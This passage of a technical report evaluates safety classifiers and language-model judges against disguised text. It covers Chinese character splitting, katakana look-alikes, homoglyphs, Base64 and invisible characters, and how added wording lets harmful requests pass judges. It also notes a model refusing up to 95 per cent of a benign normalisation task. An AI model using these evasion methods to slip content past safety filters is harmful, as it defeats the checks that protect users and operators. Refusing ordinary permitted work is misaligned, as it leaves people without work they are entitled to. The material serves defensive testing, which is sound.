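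The reserved set contains 156 Russian dialogues, each consisting of an attack request and a reply labelled harmful or safe. The miss rate on the requests was 9.0 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent on the main development set. But the reserved set has no harmless requests, so a model that flagged everything would have had a miss rate of zero.

The model did much worse on the replies, flagging 40 of the 71 safe ones. That is a false-positive rate of 56.3 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent on the main development set and 19.3 per cent on an English one. Even the lower end of the 95 per cent interval, 44.8 per cent, is far above both. The false positives included 22 of the 40 replies in which the assistant had refused the request.

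Tuning to the test is only one possible cause. The safe replies all continue role-play from attempts to break a model's rules, and the development sets may contain very little text of this kind. Oblakov and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation and describe the set as a stress test, since it is small, entirely in Russian and tried on only one trained version of the model. The testing method could also have contributed, because HiveTrace presented each reply without the original request, as if a user had written it, and told the model to judge it as a request. A role-play reply presented this way might easily resemble an attack. A product that followed HiveTrace's own instructions would present it as the assistant's reply.

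The reserved set isn't broken down by spelling change, so nobody knows how much tuning has inflated the scores in individual rows. Other evidence that guards do worse on unfamiliar prompts is suggestive at best. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports lower accuracy for ten guards on 145 newly written prompts than on public ones, but the new prompts also differed in content and were nearly all harmful.

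Statisticians call the underlying problem adaptive overfitting. Each time a team chooses a version because of its test result, the choice reflects some information about the test items. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, compares the worst-case error when a team fixes its *k* versions in advance with the worst-case error when it chooses each version after seeing earlier results. For a test of *n* items, leaving out constants, the first grows like √(log *k* / *n*), while the second can grow like √(*k* / *n*). With 20 versions, the second is about 2.6 times the first.

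Repeated use has done less harm to large image test sets. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which thousands of papers had used, accuracy fell on the new images, but little or none of the drop came from repeated use of the old ones. Models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. An evasion matrix is less protected from overuse because it is much smaller, and because engineers look at the rows that fail and write repairs for them.

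The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats a test set as compromised once information from it has reached the people building the model. One remedy it describes is to keep several test sets and, after each round, use the old one for development. For a matrix, the team should reserve whole seeds, with all their variants, instead of single rows. Each reserved group needs benign twins and every family of change, which HiveTrace's reserved set lacked.

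People have to write and label each fresh seed, which takes time. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a way to consult the same set repeatedly by limiting what each answer reveals. A team can use a simpler version, without the mathematical guarantee, by giving developers only a rounded rate per family for the reserved seeds. The team should also log every run on those seeds.

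Altered text also makes it harder to check that a reserved set is absent from the training data. HiveTrace searched its training data for runs of words from its other test sets and found at least 27.1 per cent of its Russian prompt-injection set there, so the model's 99.9 per cent catch rate on that set is weak evidence of how it handles new attacks. This final search left out the reserved set, though HiveTrace had removed matching examples earlier. The search also misses any training example that someone has transliterated or typed in another keyboard layout, because none of the words match. The team should record the original text of every altered training example and compare it with the matrix's seeds.

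## Chinese characters and the limits of a Latin-letter test

Most of HiveTrace's changes to Russian text replace, add or change the case of single letters, as do four of the five families in the invented matrix. This makes sense for an alphabet, where one letter can replace another and a table of look-alikes can reverse the change. But many Chinese characters are made up of simpler characters. For example, 加 (add) combines 力 (strength) and 口 (mouth).

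A writer can split 加 into 力口. A Chinese reader will usually recognise it, but a keyword list that contains 加 won't match it because the two parts have different code points. None of the four Unicode normalisation forms rejoins them. A check for mixed alphabets also misses the split because both parts are ordinary Chinese characters.

The writer can also replace the parts of a character with look-alikes from another script. The Japanese katakana カ and ロ look much like 力 and 口, the two parts of 加. A look-alike table that turned カロ into 力口 would still leave the two parts to be joined into 加. If the service has Japanese users, a mixed-alphabet check would have to let the text through, since Japanese normally mixes Chinese characters with katakana. A filter could therefore catch every Latin look-alike in a matrix and still miss both the split character and the katakana substitution.

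Joining the parts automatically would damage ordinary text. The characters 女 and 子 together form 好 (good), but 女子 is also a common word for "woman".

*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes eight ways to disguise a Chinese word, in three groups. Three alter a character's shape, by splitting it, swapping it for one that looks similar, or using its traditional form. Three use its sound, replacing it with a character that sounds similar, with its spelling in pinyin (the standard romanisation), or with the first letter of that spelling. The other two reorder characters or replace them with emojis. Four native speakers rated the readability of the altered sentences from 1 to 5. Traditional characters averaged 4.5, but split characters and pinyin initials averaged only 3.5, so a tester can't assume that every variant keeps its meaning.

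### How SinoGlyphBench pairs its texts

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the two changes shown above, splitting characters and borrowing shapes from other scripts. The researchers took 980 texts from three existing collections of Chinese posts and gave each text one of four labels. "Hostile" texts attack a social group and "abusive" texts attack individuals or an unspecified target; both count as harmful. "Benign" texts do neither, and "context-dependent" texts are too unclear to judge; both count as texts that a moderator should leave alone.

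For each text, annotators marked the short phrases that decide the label, which the researchers call anchors. The researchers then made versions with changes only in the anchors, only in the surrounding text, or in both. To keep the comparison fair, they also selected a stricter set of 157 texts in which the anchors and the surrounding text have the same number of characters that the method can change.

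Twelve language models from six developers judged the texts. Each result on an altered text is paired with the same model's result on the unaltered version, with the same instructions and the same form of input, either text or an image of the text. This produced 176,916 pairs.

The altered characters were readable, as two annotators who saw 572 altered forms without context named the right character in 99.1 per cent of their answers. The labels are less certain, because two independent annotators reached a kappa of only 0.333 before the team reconciled their labels (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement). The unaltered texts are also imperfect controls, because they keep any disguise the original posters used, and one of the three collections consists of posts with words disguised by sound.

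### A five-point loss that hides larger changes

Across all pairs, the models' accuracy on the four labels fell by 5.0 percentage points. The miss rate on harmful texts rose by 6.1 points and the false-positive rate by 4.7. Moving a threshold could not reverse both increases. Together, the two increases reduced the harm gap, the measure used earlier for chat models, by 10.8 points.

The 5.0-point drop in accuracy is a net figure. Accuracy was only about 50 per cent on the unaltered texts, according to the counts for each label, and about 45 per cent on the altered ones. The models lost 24.3 per cent of their correct decisions, or about 12 points of accuracy, so they must have gained about 7 points on texts they had previously misjudged. Some of these gains are probably luck. Accuracy on context-dependent texts, for example, rose from 5.9 to 10.1 per cent, perhaps because strange characters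 make any text look unclear. An operator who recorded only overall accuracy would see a loss of 5 points instead of 12.

| Characters changed | Loss of accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Surrounding text only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Changing the anchors did more damage than changing the text around them, even after the researchers controlled for the number of characters changed. But false alarms rose by similar amounts in both cases, by 5.1 points when only the anchors changed and by 4.8 when only the surrounding text did. This suggests that the models treated unusual characters as a sign of harm wherever they appeared. Wang and colleagues warn against building a filter that does this, because dialect, creative typography and mixed scripts are not harmful in themselves.

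### What helped

The simplest remedy was to warn the models in their instructions that the text might be disguised. In the stricter set, this warning raised the share of correct decisions kept from 83.6 to 84.6 per cent for split characters, and from 76.2 to 77.6 per cent for borrowed shapes.

Some models gained much more from the warning. When both the anchors and the surrounding text had borrowed shapes, GPT-5.5 kept 66.7 per cent of its correct decisions without the warning and 76.8 per cent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse, falling from 62.8 to 58.1 per cent. For two models from the Intern family, the warning helped less when it included examples of altered characters.

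Showing the models an image of the text helped with borrowed shapes but not with split characters:

| Input, without a warning | Split characters: correct decisions kept | Borrowed shapes: correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Text, twelve models | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Image, ten models | 78.1% | 80.7% |

カ and 力 look alike in an image, but their code points do not reflect the resemblance. However, the two rows cover different groups of models, and changing only the font could improve or worsen the Intern models' results.

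The choice of model mattered more than any of these remedies. With borrowed shapes throughout the text and no warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 91.5 per cent of its correct decisions and Intern-S1-Pro kept 43.3 per cent. Each figure is based on only about 100 correct decisions, but the 48-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

Training on a few altered examples is riskier. After Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on ten, for two kinds of alteration its detection rate rose from under 60 to over 98 per cent, but the share of normal Chinese text it wrongly flagged rose from 2 to over 30 per cent. Native speakers who checked its answers found that it still did not understand the altered text.

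### Why 400 variants are not 400 tests

The 176,916 pairs in SinoGlyphBench come from at most 980 source texts. If a text is hard to judge, most of its versions will be hard too. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate their uncertainty with a bootstrap clustered by source text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw source texts at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many as the original set.
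2. Include every result for each text drawn, and count them twice if the text comes up twice.
3. Recalculate the overall figure.
4. Repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the figures.

The models made about 89,000 correct decisions on the unaltered text, and 75.7 per cent of these stayed correct after the change. If the decisions were independent, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 0.3 percentage points on either side. The clustered interval runs from 74.0 to 77.4 per cent, about six times as wide. The 89,000 decisions therefore carry roughly as much information as 2,400 independent ones.

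The invented matrix has the same problem, with 400 variants from 20 seeds. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a formula from survey research for the loss of information, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of variants per seed, and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same seed. Dividing the number of variants by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative. For the matrix, *n* is 20:

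| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent tests | 95% interval for a miss rate of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 21% to 29% |
| 0.1 | 138 | 18% to 32% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 14% to 36% |
| 1 | 20 | 6% to 44% |

Adding seeds is more useful than adding variants. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 seeds with four variants each also make 400 rows, but those rows are equivalent to about 211 independent tests instead of 60.

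Translating the seeds does not add independent tests either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the versions of a question in different languages as one cluster. For a mathematics test with 250 questions and 2,500 translated items, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 3.05 for a reading test with many questions about each passage. A team that translates its 20 seeds into ten languages has 200 messages but only 20 clusters.

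Twenty is also a small number for these methods. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, because standard corrections produce intervals that are too narrow with fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also argues against simple intervals for small tests and instead uses a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. For larger sets, the Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters.

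All the seeds in the matrix go through the same 20 changes, so resampling the seeds shows how the miss rate might differ with new seeds but not with new changes. Wang and colleagues checked a similar gap by resampling the twelve models instead of the texts. Their interval widened to between 71.0 and 81.9 per cent, so their average is a rough guide to a model they did not test.

### Cleaning real look-alikes

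*The Lies Characters Tell*, by Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), provides better evidence about normalisers for Latin letters. They took 1,000 tweets from an earlier collection of offensive tweets with look-alike letters and wrote out the plain form of every disguised word, which gave them 2,433 real disguises for 982 words. They then inserted these disguises into another collection of tweets, producing 29,846 altered tweets whose plain versions they knew.

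The study compared four ordinary tools with two methods that use a language model. In the "direct" method, the model replaces every non-Latin character with the Latin letter it stands for. In the "indirect" method, a script first replaces those characters with blanks, and the model fills them in. The table shows how similar each result was to the plain text, where 1 is the highest possible score. For the 700 real tweets, the plain text is a version that people cleaned by hand.

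| Treatment | 28,746 altered tweets | 700 real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| NFC | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| cyrtranslit | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The normalisation forms did not help, as expected from their definitions. Unidecode and cyrtranslit convert Cyrillic letters by sound, which often gives the wrong letter when the disguise is based on shape. The Cyrillic "р" looks like a Latin "p" but sounds like "r", so "apple" spelt with one such letter becomes "aprle".

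Cooper and colleagues also ran four hate-speech classifiers on the 700 real tweets, without first training them on this data:

| Text given to the classifier | Miss rate, classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 43% | 56% | 73% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 17% | 16% | 51% | 25% |
| Cleaned by people | 17% | 16% | 49% | 22% |

The direct method worked almost as well as human cleaning, and the share of flags that were correct also rose for all four classifiers. The reported results for the ordinary tools are less reliable. NFC barely changes these tweets, yet the fourth classifier's miss rate is 56 per cent after NFC and 84 per cent without it, so something else probably differed between the runs.

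A language model also makes mistakes that a table of characters would not. Both models sometimes replaced letters in swear words with asterisks, which hides those words from a keyword list. With some sets of examples in its instructions, Llama refused to process more than a tenth of the tweets, and with the worst set it refused 95 per cent. A matrix should record such refusals as normaliser errors.

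The study's disguises were mostly Cyrillic letters in English tweets. Replacing every non-Latin character would ruin a genuine Russian message and leave nothing of a Chinese one. A multilingual service would therefore need to replace characters only in words meant to be in Latin letters.

### What crude cleaning destroys

Zero-width characters illustrate the problem. Persian needs the non-joiner, as the words for "a letter" and "names of" showed, and several South Asian languages need joiners too. Python wiki's *Zwj and Zwnj As Identifiers* lists Malayalam, Kannada and Sinhala among the languages that use them extensively.

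A ban on these characters can exclude people's names. In *Cannot create a username containing a Zero width joiner*, rathne reported that the Sinhala Wikipedia rejected user names such as "නන්දිමිත්‍ර", in which a zero-width joiner helps form one of the letters. Developers agreed that the request was reasonable but pointed out that putting a joiner between "Cat" and "rope" creates a different name that looks identical to "Catrope". The request was still open in March 2026, more than eleven years after Wikimedia moved it to its current tracking system.

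One solution is to accept a joiner only where it has a function. Unicode (2023) included worked examples for Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala in a draft of its standard for identifiers such as user names. The current version leaves these context checks to the Unicode security standard. A chat filter could likewise delete a joiner between two Latin letters and keep one between two Sinhala letters.

Accents and other combining marks need similar care. The Unicode Consortium notes that many languages require them. If a normaliser deletes every combining mark from "हिन्दी" ("Hindi"), it removes the vowel signs and leaves "हनद". Pinyin uses accents to show tone. Without them, 打人 (to beat someone) and 大人 (a grown-up) are both "da ren", so a filter that compares toneless pinyin would confuse a harmless word with a violent one.

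Some emojis also depend on invisible characters. A woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop appear as one picture of a woman at a computer, and deleting the joiner makes the woman and laptop appear separately. Other emojis contain variation selectors. The flag emojis that triggered Microsoft's first signature are a related case.

The Consortium advises software to ignore these invisible characters when comparing identifiers that are displayed in one form and compared in another. An operator can follow this advice on the temporary copy of a text that the filter checks against a keyword list, but should not apply a rule designed for user names to everything people write.

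### Rows for a multilingual service

A service with Chinese-speaking users needs rows for changes of shape, sound and order, each with ordinary text that a careless repair would damage. The last two rows in this table apply to other languages as well:

| Row to add | Harmless example | Ordinary text to run beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Character split into parts | 加 as 力口 | 女子 (woman), whose characters also form 好 |
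| Parts borrowed from another script | 加 as カロ | Japanese text with katakana |
| Part of a character removed | 池 (pond) as 也 | Sentences with 也 (also) |
| Traditional form among simplified ones | 乐 (happiness) as 樂 | Posts from Taiwan or Hong Kong |
| Pinyin without tones | 大人 (grown-up) as "da ren" | Pinyin in a language lesson |
| Characters reordered | 海上 (at sea) as 上海 | Messages about Shanghai |
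| Unneeded joiner | "cocoa" with U+200D inside | Sinhala names, Persian words and joined emojis |
| Unneeded accent | "cocoá" | Hindi and Vietnamese text |

For shape changes, the tester should run separate versions that alter the harmful phrase, the surrounding text, and both. If the service accepts pictures, the tester should also run each version as an image. The matrix should include wrong-keyboard rows wherever users switch between two layouts, as in the Russian test.

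An operator can look for gaps in its coverage by starting with the Unicode Consortium's list of 28 scripts in widespread modern use and marking those that occur in its traffic. One script may need several sets of rows, since English and Vietnamese both use Latin letters but treat accents very differently. Native speakers should write new seeds for each language, because translated seeds would leave the number of clusters unchanged and miss disguises that depend on local spelling or pronunciation. If a language has traffic but no rows, the operator should list it as "not tested" and leave it out of the overall miss rate.

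## Replacing a small classifier with a language model

Cooper and colleagues used a language model to clean up disguised words before a classifier judged them. An operator can also have the language model judge the message directly. This layer, which researchers call a judge, receives the message with written questions, such as whether the message asks for help with a crime, and returns a verdict.

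### Eight judges on the same requests

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight systems on the same texts. Five are general language models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of the open-weight model GLM. The sixth, TypeSafe AI's Jev, writes no text and returns a probability for each possible answer to the operator's questions. The other two, Llama Guard 3 8B and Prompt Guard 2, are purpose-built safety classifiers from Meta.

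For the test of user requests, the researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They counted a request as flagged if the system did anything other than let it pass. They also sent each request twice more, unchanged, to measure how often the system's action changed.

| System | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Median delay | Different action on a repeat |
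|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 21% | 27% | 0.7 s | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21% | 15% | 4.6 s | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 17% | 3.9 s | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 12% | 12% | 11.1 s | 5.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19% | 9% | 8.7 s | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11% | 12% | 23.9 s | 8.6% |

The miss rates have 95 per cent intervals of roughly six to nine points either side, so most of the differences between the rates could be due to chance.

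Llama Guard and Prompt Guard are missing from the table because they can't answer the set of questions used in this test. The study therefore doesn't show how replacing Llama Guard would affect the detection of disguised requests. It also compares them on ordinary phishing e-mails, where Llama Guard caught 52 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of legitimate mail. The other six caught between 61 and 81 per cent and wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent.

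Li and colleagues then altered the harmful requests and counted, for each judge, how many of the requests it had flagged in plain text now passed. After translation into Chinese, 8 to 14 per cent passed, depending on the judge, and the differences were too small to rank the six judges. Jev let through 10 per cent in Base64, 9 per cent in leetspeak and none with homoglyphs. The other five judges each let some homoglyph requests through.

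These rates are lower than the miss rates a matrix would record, because they leave out requests that the judge already missed. Jev missed 21 of the 100 plain requests, and Base64 caused it to miss 10 per cent of the other 79, or about 8. If it also misses the first 21 in Base64, its miss rate for Base64 is about 29 per cent. The altered set also has no benign twins, so it can't measure over-blocking.

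In the first attempt at the translation test, the model that translated the requests silently refused 43 per cent of them. Jev then appeared to let through 8 per cent and the language models 23 to 38 per cent, but this gap disappeared once every request had a real translation. A refusal contains nothing for a judge to catch, so a tester who generates variants with a language model should check every output before the run.

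### What language models can read

The main argument for a language-model judge is that it can recover altered text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested this with variation selectors, the invisible characters that Unicode's recent security advice covers. They inserted one, two or three after every character of school mathematics problems and counted correct answers:

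| Model | Unaltered | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Larger models did better within a family, but performance also depended on the family. Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-30B but could hardly read the text.

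The insertions break words into single-character tokens and add noise between them. To separate these effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models unaltered problems with every character as its own token. Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent, while Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9 to 24.0. HiveTrace's guard started from that smallest model, but its training included altered text, and spotting harm is a different task from arithmetic. The figures therefore don't transfer directly, though they do suggest that a small filter starts at a disadvantage on text split this way.

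With Qwen3-30B's reasoning mode off, splitting the words lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, but adding one invisible character after each letter lowered it by about 51, so most of the loss came from the noise. Telling the model to remove the meaningless characters raised its accuracy from 43.4 to 66.0 per cent, and a worked example raised it to 78.8. A normaliser that deletes variation selectors would recover the original text of these problems exactly, using almost no compute.

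The study doesn't cover typing errors or shuffled letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites earlier evidence that large models have some resilience to shuffled letters. It also examines words that become identical once their inner letters are sorted, such as "casual" and "causal". When such a word is shuffled, a judge can recover it only from context. For typing errors, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a generator that follows each language's keyboard layout and alters long words more often than short ones. A tester could use it to make realistic rows.

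Evidence on newer models is patchy. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular language models recognise many look-alike characters in exam questions but still fail on some that people read easily. Results also differed widely among the 2026 models that Wang and colleagues tested on Chinese text. Zhuo and colleagues tested older models, so their results may understate what the best current models can read.

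### When the main model reads more than the filter

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) offers an explanation for these differences. Very different models declined along nearly the same curve when whole words were dropped from the text, but they diverged when single characters were changed, because one edit makes the tokeniser divide the surrounding word differently. A small filter may therefore be unable to interpret a variant that the large main model behind it can.

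Even a classifier that reads the main model's own internal activity may miss altered messages. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe, a very small classifier, on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. They then added about three ordinary typing errors to each message. Another language model checked pairs of clean and altered messages across three models and judged that the intent survived in 94.6 per cent. With the false positive rate at 1 per cent, the errors raised the probe's miss rate from 2.6 to 14.6 per cent.

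The disturbance from a typing error faded within about ten tokens, so David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and had the probe read from there. This reduced the loss from 12.0 points to 0.6. The main model already contained the necessary information, but the probe had been reading it from a bad position.

A main model can also fail to understand a variant. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, in plain text and in six altered forms. The models misunderstood 0.3 per cent of the plain requests, 0.7 per cent of those with invisible characters, 6.3 per cent with homoglyphs, 36.5 per cent in leetspeak and 65.6 per cent in Base64. For example, Mistral 7B answered one encoded request with a recipe for tomato sauce. Some of the altered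 forms also added emojis or extra wording, so the rates don't measure the effect of changed spelling alone.

The five models gave 343 harmful answers out of 1,500 in plain text and only 2 in Base64. Of the 343 requests that got harmful answers in plain text, the models misunderstood 299 in Base64 and responded safely to only 34. A test that counted only harmful answers would therefore make the models look safer in Base64 than they were.

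The protection disappears if the operator installs a main model that reads Base64 well. The filter still misses the same variants, but more of them now do harm. Testers should therefore store the variants they discarded because the old main model couldn't read them.

### Comparing judges at the same false-positive rate

A new judge can have a lower miss rate simply because it flags more of everything. Suppose the operator of the invented filter replaces its classifier with a language-model judge. At the judge's default threshold, misses fall from 100 of the 400 variants to 60, which looks like a clear improvement. The tester then adjusts both thresholds until the two layers flag the same number of benign twins:

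| Layer and threshold (invented) | Benign twins flagged | Variants missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, 0.80 | 24 (6%) | 100 (25%) |
| New judge, 0.50 | 48 (12%) | 60 (15%) |
| Old classifier, 0.65 | 48 (12%) | 56 (14%) |
| New judge, 0.70 | 24 (6%) | 108 (27%) |

At a false-positive rate of 12 per cent, the old classifier misses 56 variants and the new judge misses 60. At 6 per cent, they miss 100 and 108. Differences of this size mean little with only 20 seeds, but the apparent gain of 40 catches disappears when the two are compared at the same false-positive rate. The operator could have achieved that gain by lowering the old classifier's threshold, with the same increase in false alarms.

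The example uses the twins for simplicity. A service's operator should choose a tolerable false-positive rate, set each layer's threshold on the same separate sample of ordinary harmless messages, and keep that threshold for every row of the matrix. If the threshold changed for each variant family, the matrix would describe a filter that nobody can run, because the operator can't know in advance which family a message belongs to.

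The sample has to be large, because 1 per cent of 400 messages is 4, and a count of 4 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 2.5 per cent. Some layers also can't be set to the chosen rate. Li and colleagues aimed for 1 per cent with Prompt Guard on their test of hidden instructions, but the actual rate was 4 to 5 per cent because so many harmless texts shared the same score. A language model that gives a probability in its answer may have the same problem if it mostly gives a few round numbers.

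Guards with similar overall scores can perform very differently when false positives must be kept low. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) introduces LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that returns a verdict after one pass over the text. It compares LeanGuard with GuardReasoner-1B, a guard with 1.24 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning first. Their average F1 scores were almost equal, at 82.9 and 82.1. With false positives held at 1 per cent, LeanGuard caught 44.8 per cent of harmful items and GuardReasoner-1B caught only 10.1 per cent. Na attributes the difference to GuardReasoner-1B's scores clustering near 0 and 1, which makes it hard for a strict threshold to separate harmful items from harmless ones.

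At that setting even LeanGuard misses more than half of the harmful items, so neither model would be adequate as the only layer. The two models differ in design and earlier training as well as in whether they reason. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Na trained two versions of a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data. The version with reasoning had an F1 of 81.35, and the version without it had an F1 of 81.42.

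Na's robustness tests put errors in the training labels but didn't alter the spelling of the messages, so reasoning might still help with disguised text. In Zhuo and colleagues' test with one invisible character after each letter, Qwen3-30B answered 49.6 per cent of problems correctly when it first wrote out a cleaned version, and 33 per cent when it didn't. Some problems may have been easier to clean than others, but telling the model to clean the text also raised its accuracy. An operator who wants to know whether a reasoning guard is worth its cost should therefore compare it with a non-reasoning guard on the altered rows, at the same false-positive rate.

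### Delay, changing verdicts and planted instructions

Na estimates that the reasoning guard needs about 100 times as much computation per verdict as LeanGuard. A judge that takes 4 to 24 seconds keeps users waiting for every reply that depends on its verdict. It also slows testing. Running all 840 rows of the invented matrix one at a time would take about 10 minutes with Jev and five and a half hours with GLM-5.1. These times include delay from the commercial relay through which Li and colleagues reached the language models, so a direct connection might be faster.

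Small differences between runs are hard to interpret because a language model's verdict on the same request can change. GPT-6 Astra chose a different action on 7.5 per cent of repeated requests. At that rate, 63 of the 840 rows would change between two runs of the same filter. Some of those changes would be between "review" and "block", so fewer rows would change from caught to missed. Verdicts also changed, in about 5 per cent of cases, when Na regenerated a reasoning guard's reasoning several times and took the majority verdict.

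A judge that follows written instructions might also follow instructions planted in the message, but the crude version of this attack barely works on current large models. When Li and colleagues added commands to the judge or excuses for the request, at most 6 per cent of flagged requests passed any of the six judges. Adding a sentence that asked for something milder than the request itself got 56 per cent past GPT-6 Astra and 9 per cent past Jev. Li and colleagues note that some of these passes may be correct, because a judge can reasonably allow the milder question.

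Small language models appear much easier to fool than purpose-built classifiers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) placed harmless wording around harmful text that three small models had correctly flagged. Depending on the model, between 57 and 100 per cent of those verdicts flipped under at least one of four wordings, though the highest figure rests on only 16 cases. The same wordings flipped 3.4 per cent of a purpose-built classifier's verdicts.

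However, purpose-built classifiers aren't always safer. In Li and colleagues' phishing test, adding one sentence about the e-mail's purpose made Llama Guard 3 miss 62 per cent of the messages it had caught before. The language models missed between 0 and 28 per cent of the messages they had caught, and Jev missed none. A matrix that compares classifiers with language models therefore needs rows with added wording as well as rows with altered spellings, and it needs the same added wording around harmless messages.

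The cost and delay are easier to justify if the small classifier still checks all traffic and passes only uncertain cases to the language model. In the invented matrix, row 07-homoglyph-1 scores 0.74 against a threshold of 0.80, so it would be passed on. A Base64 variant that scores 0.05 would not be, although a language model might be able to decode it. The operator should therefore also pass on messages with unusual characters or text that looks encoded, whatever their score, and use the benign twins to estimate how many harmless messages will be sent to the language model.

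## Re-running the matrix after an update

A content filter can start to behave differently when a supplier replaces the model behind it, even if the filter's operator has changed nothing. Ma, Yang and Kästner studied this in 2023 with toxicity detection, a task close to content filtering, in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2024). The models they tested are long out of date, but their reasons for changing how testers compare versions still apply.

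### A toxicity filter on a changing service

Ma and colleagues asked five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label texts as toxic or non-toxic. They used 1,000 online comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 discussions from GitHub, 74 of them toxic. They also tried four sets of instructions. The table shows accuracy for some of the combinations:

| Version and release date | Comments, short instruction | Comments, detailed instruction | Comments, short instruction and two examples | GitHub, short instruction |
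|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, March 2022 | 80.3% | 86.1% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| text-davinci-003, November 2022 | 86.2% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 65.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, March 2023 | 76.7% | 91.5% | 73.3% | 81.0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, June 2023 | 67.1% | 92.8% | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | 68.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% | 63.8% |

Ma and colleagues counted every move from an older version to a newer one as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8 per cent of the combinations of update, instruction and dataset. One update, from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, raised accuracy on the comments by 11.8 points on average but lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8.

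Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error increased. Only 4.1 per cent of the comments are toxic, so a filter that flagged nothing would score 95.9 per cent, better than any entry in the table. With the detailed instruction, errors on the comments rose from 72 in the June 2023 version to 267 in the September version. At most 41 of the 267 can be missed toxic comments, so the September version must have wrongly flagged, or failed to label, at least 226 harmless ones. On the GitHub set, the updates mostly caused misses. Toxic discussions made up 42.5 per cent of that set but 90 per cent of the verdicts that changed from right to wrong.

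The best instruction also changed. The detailed instruction was the most accurate on the comments until the last version, when the one with two examples beat it by 8.7 points. Some updates were silent. A developer who used the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" moved from the March version to the June version without changing any code.

In ordinary software, a single failing regression test usually points to a bug. Ma and colleagues argue that this rule can't work for language models, because 10.9 per cent of individual predictions went from right to wrong across the updates. Overall accuracy is too coarse to use instead, so they recommend testing groups of related items and failing an update when a group's result moves beyond a set limit. They also recommend recording the versions of both the instructions and the model, and allowing for outputs that vary between runs. They needed extra labels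 to form their groups, but an evasion matrix is already divided into variant families.

### Predicting which items will break

If testers could tell in advance which items an update would break, they could check only those. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would predict this in five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using exam questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Some signals came from one version alone, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, for instance by measuring how much the update changed the probability of the words in an answer.

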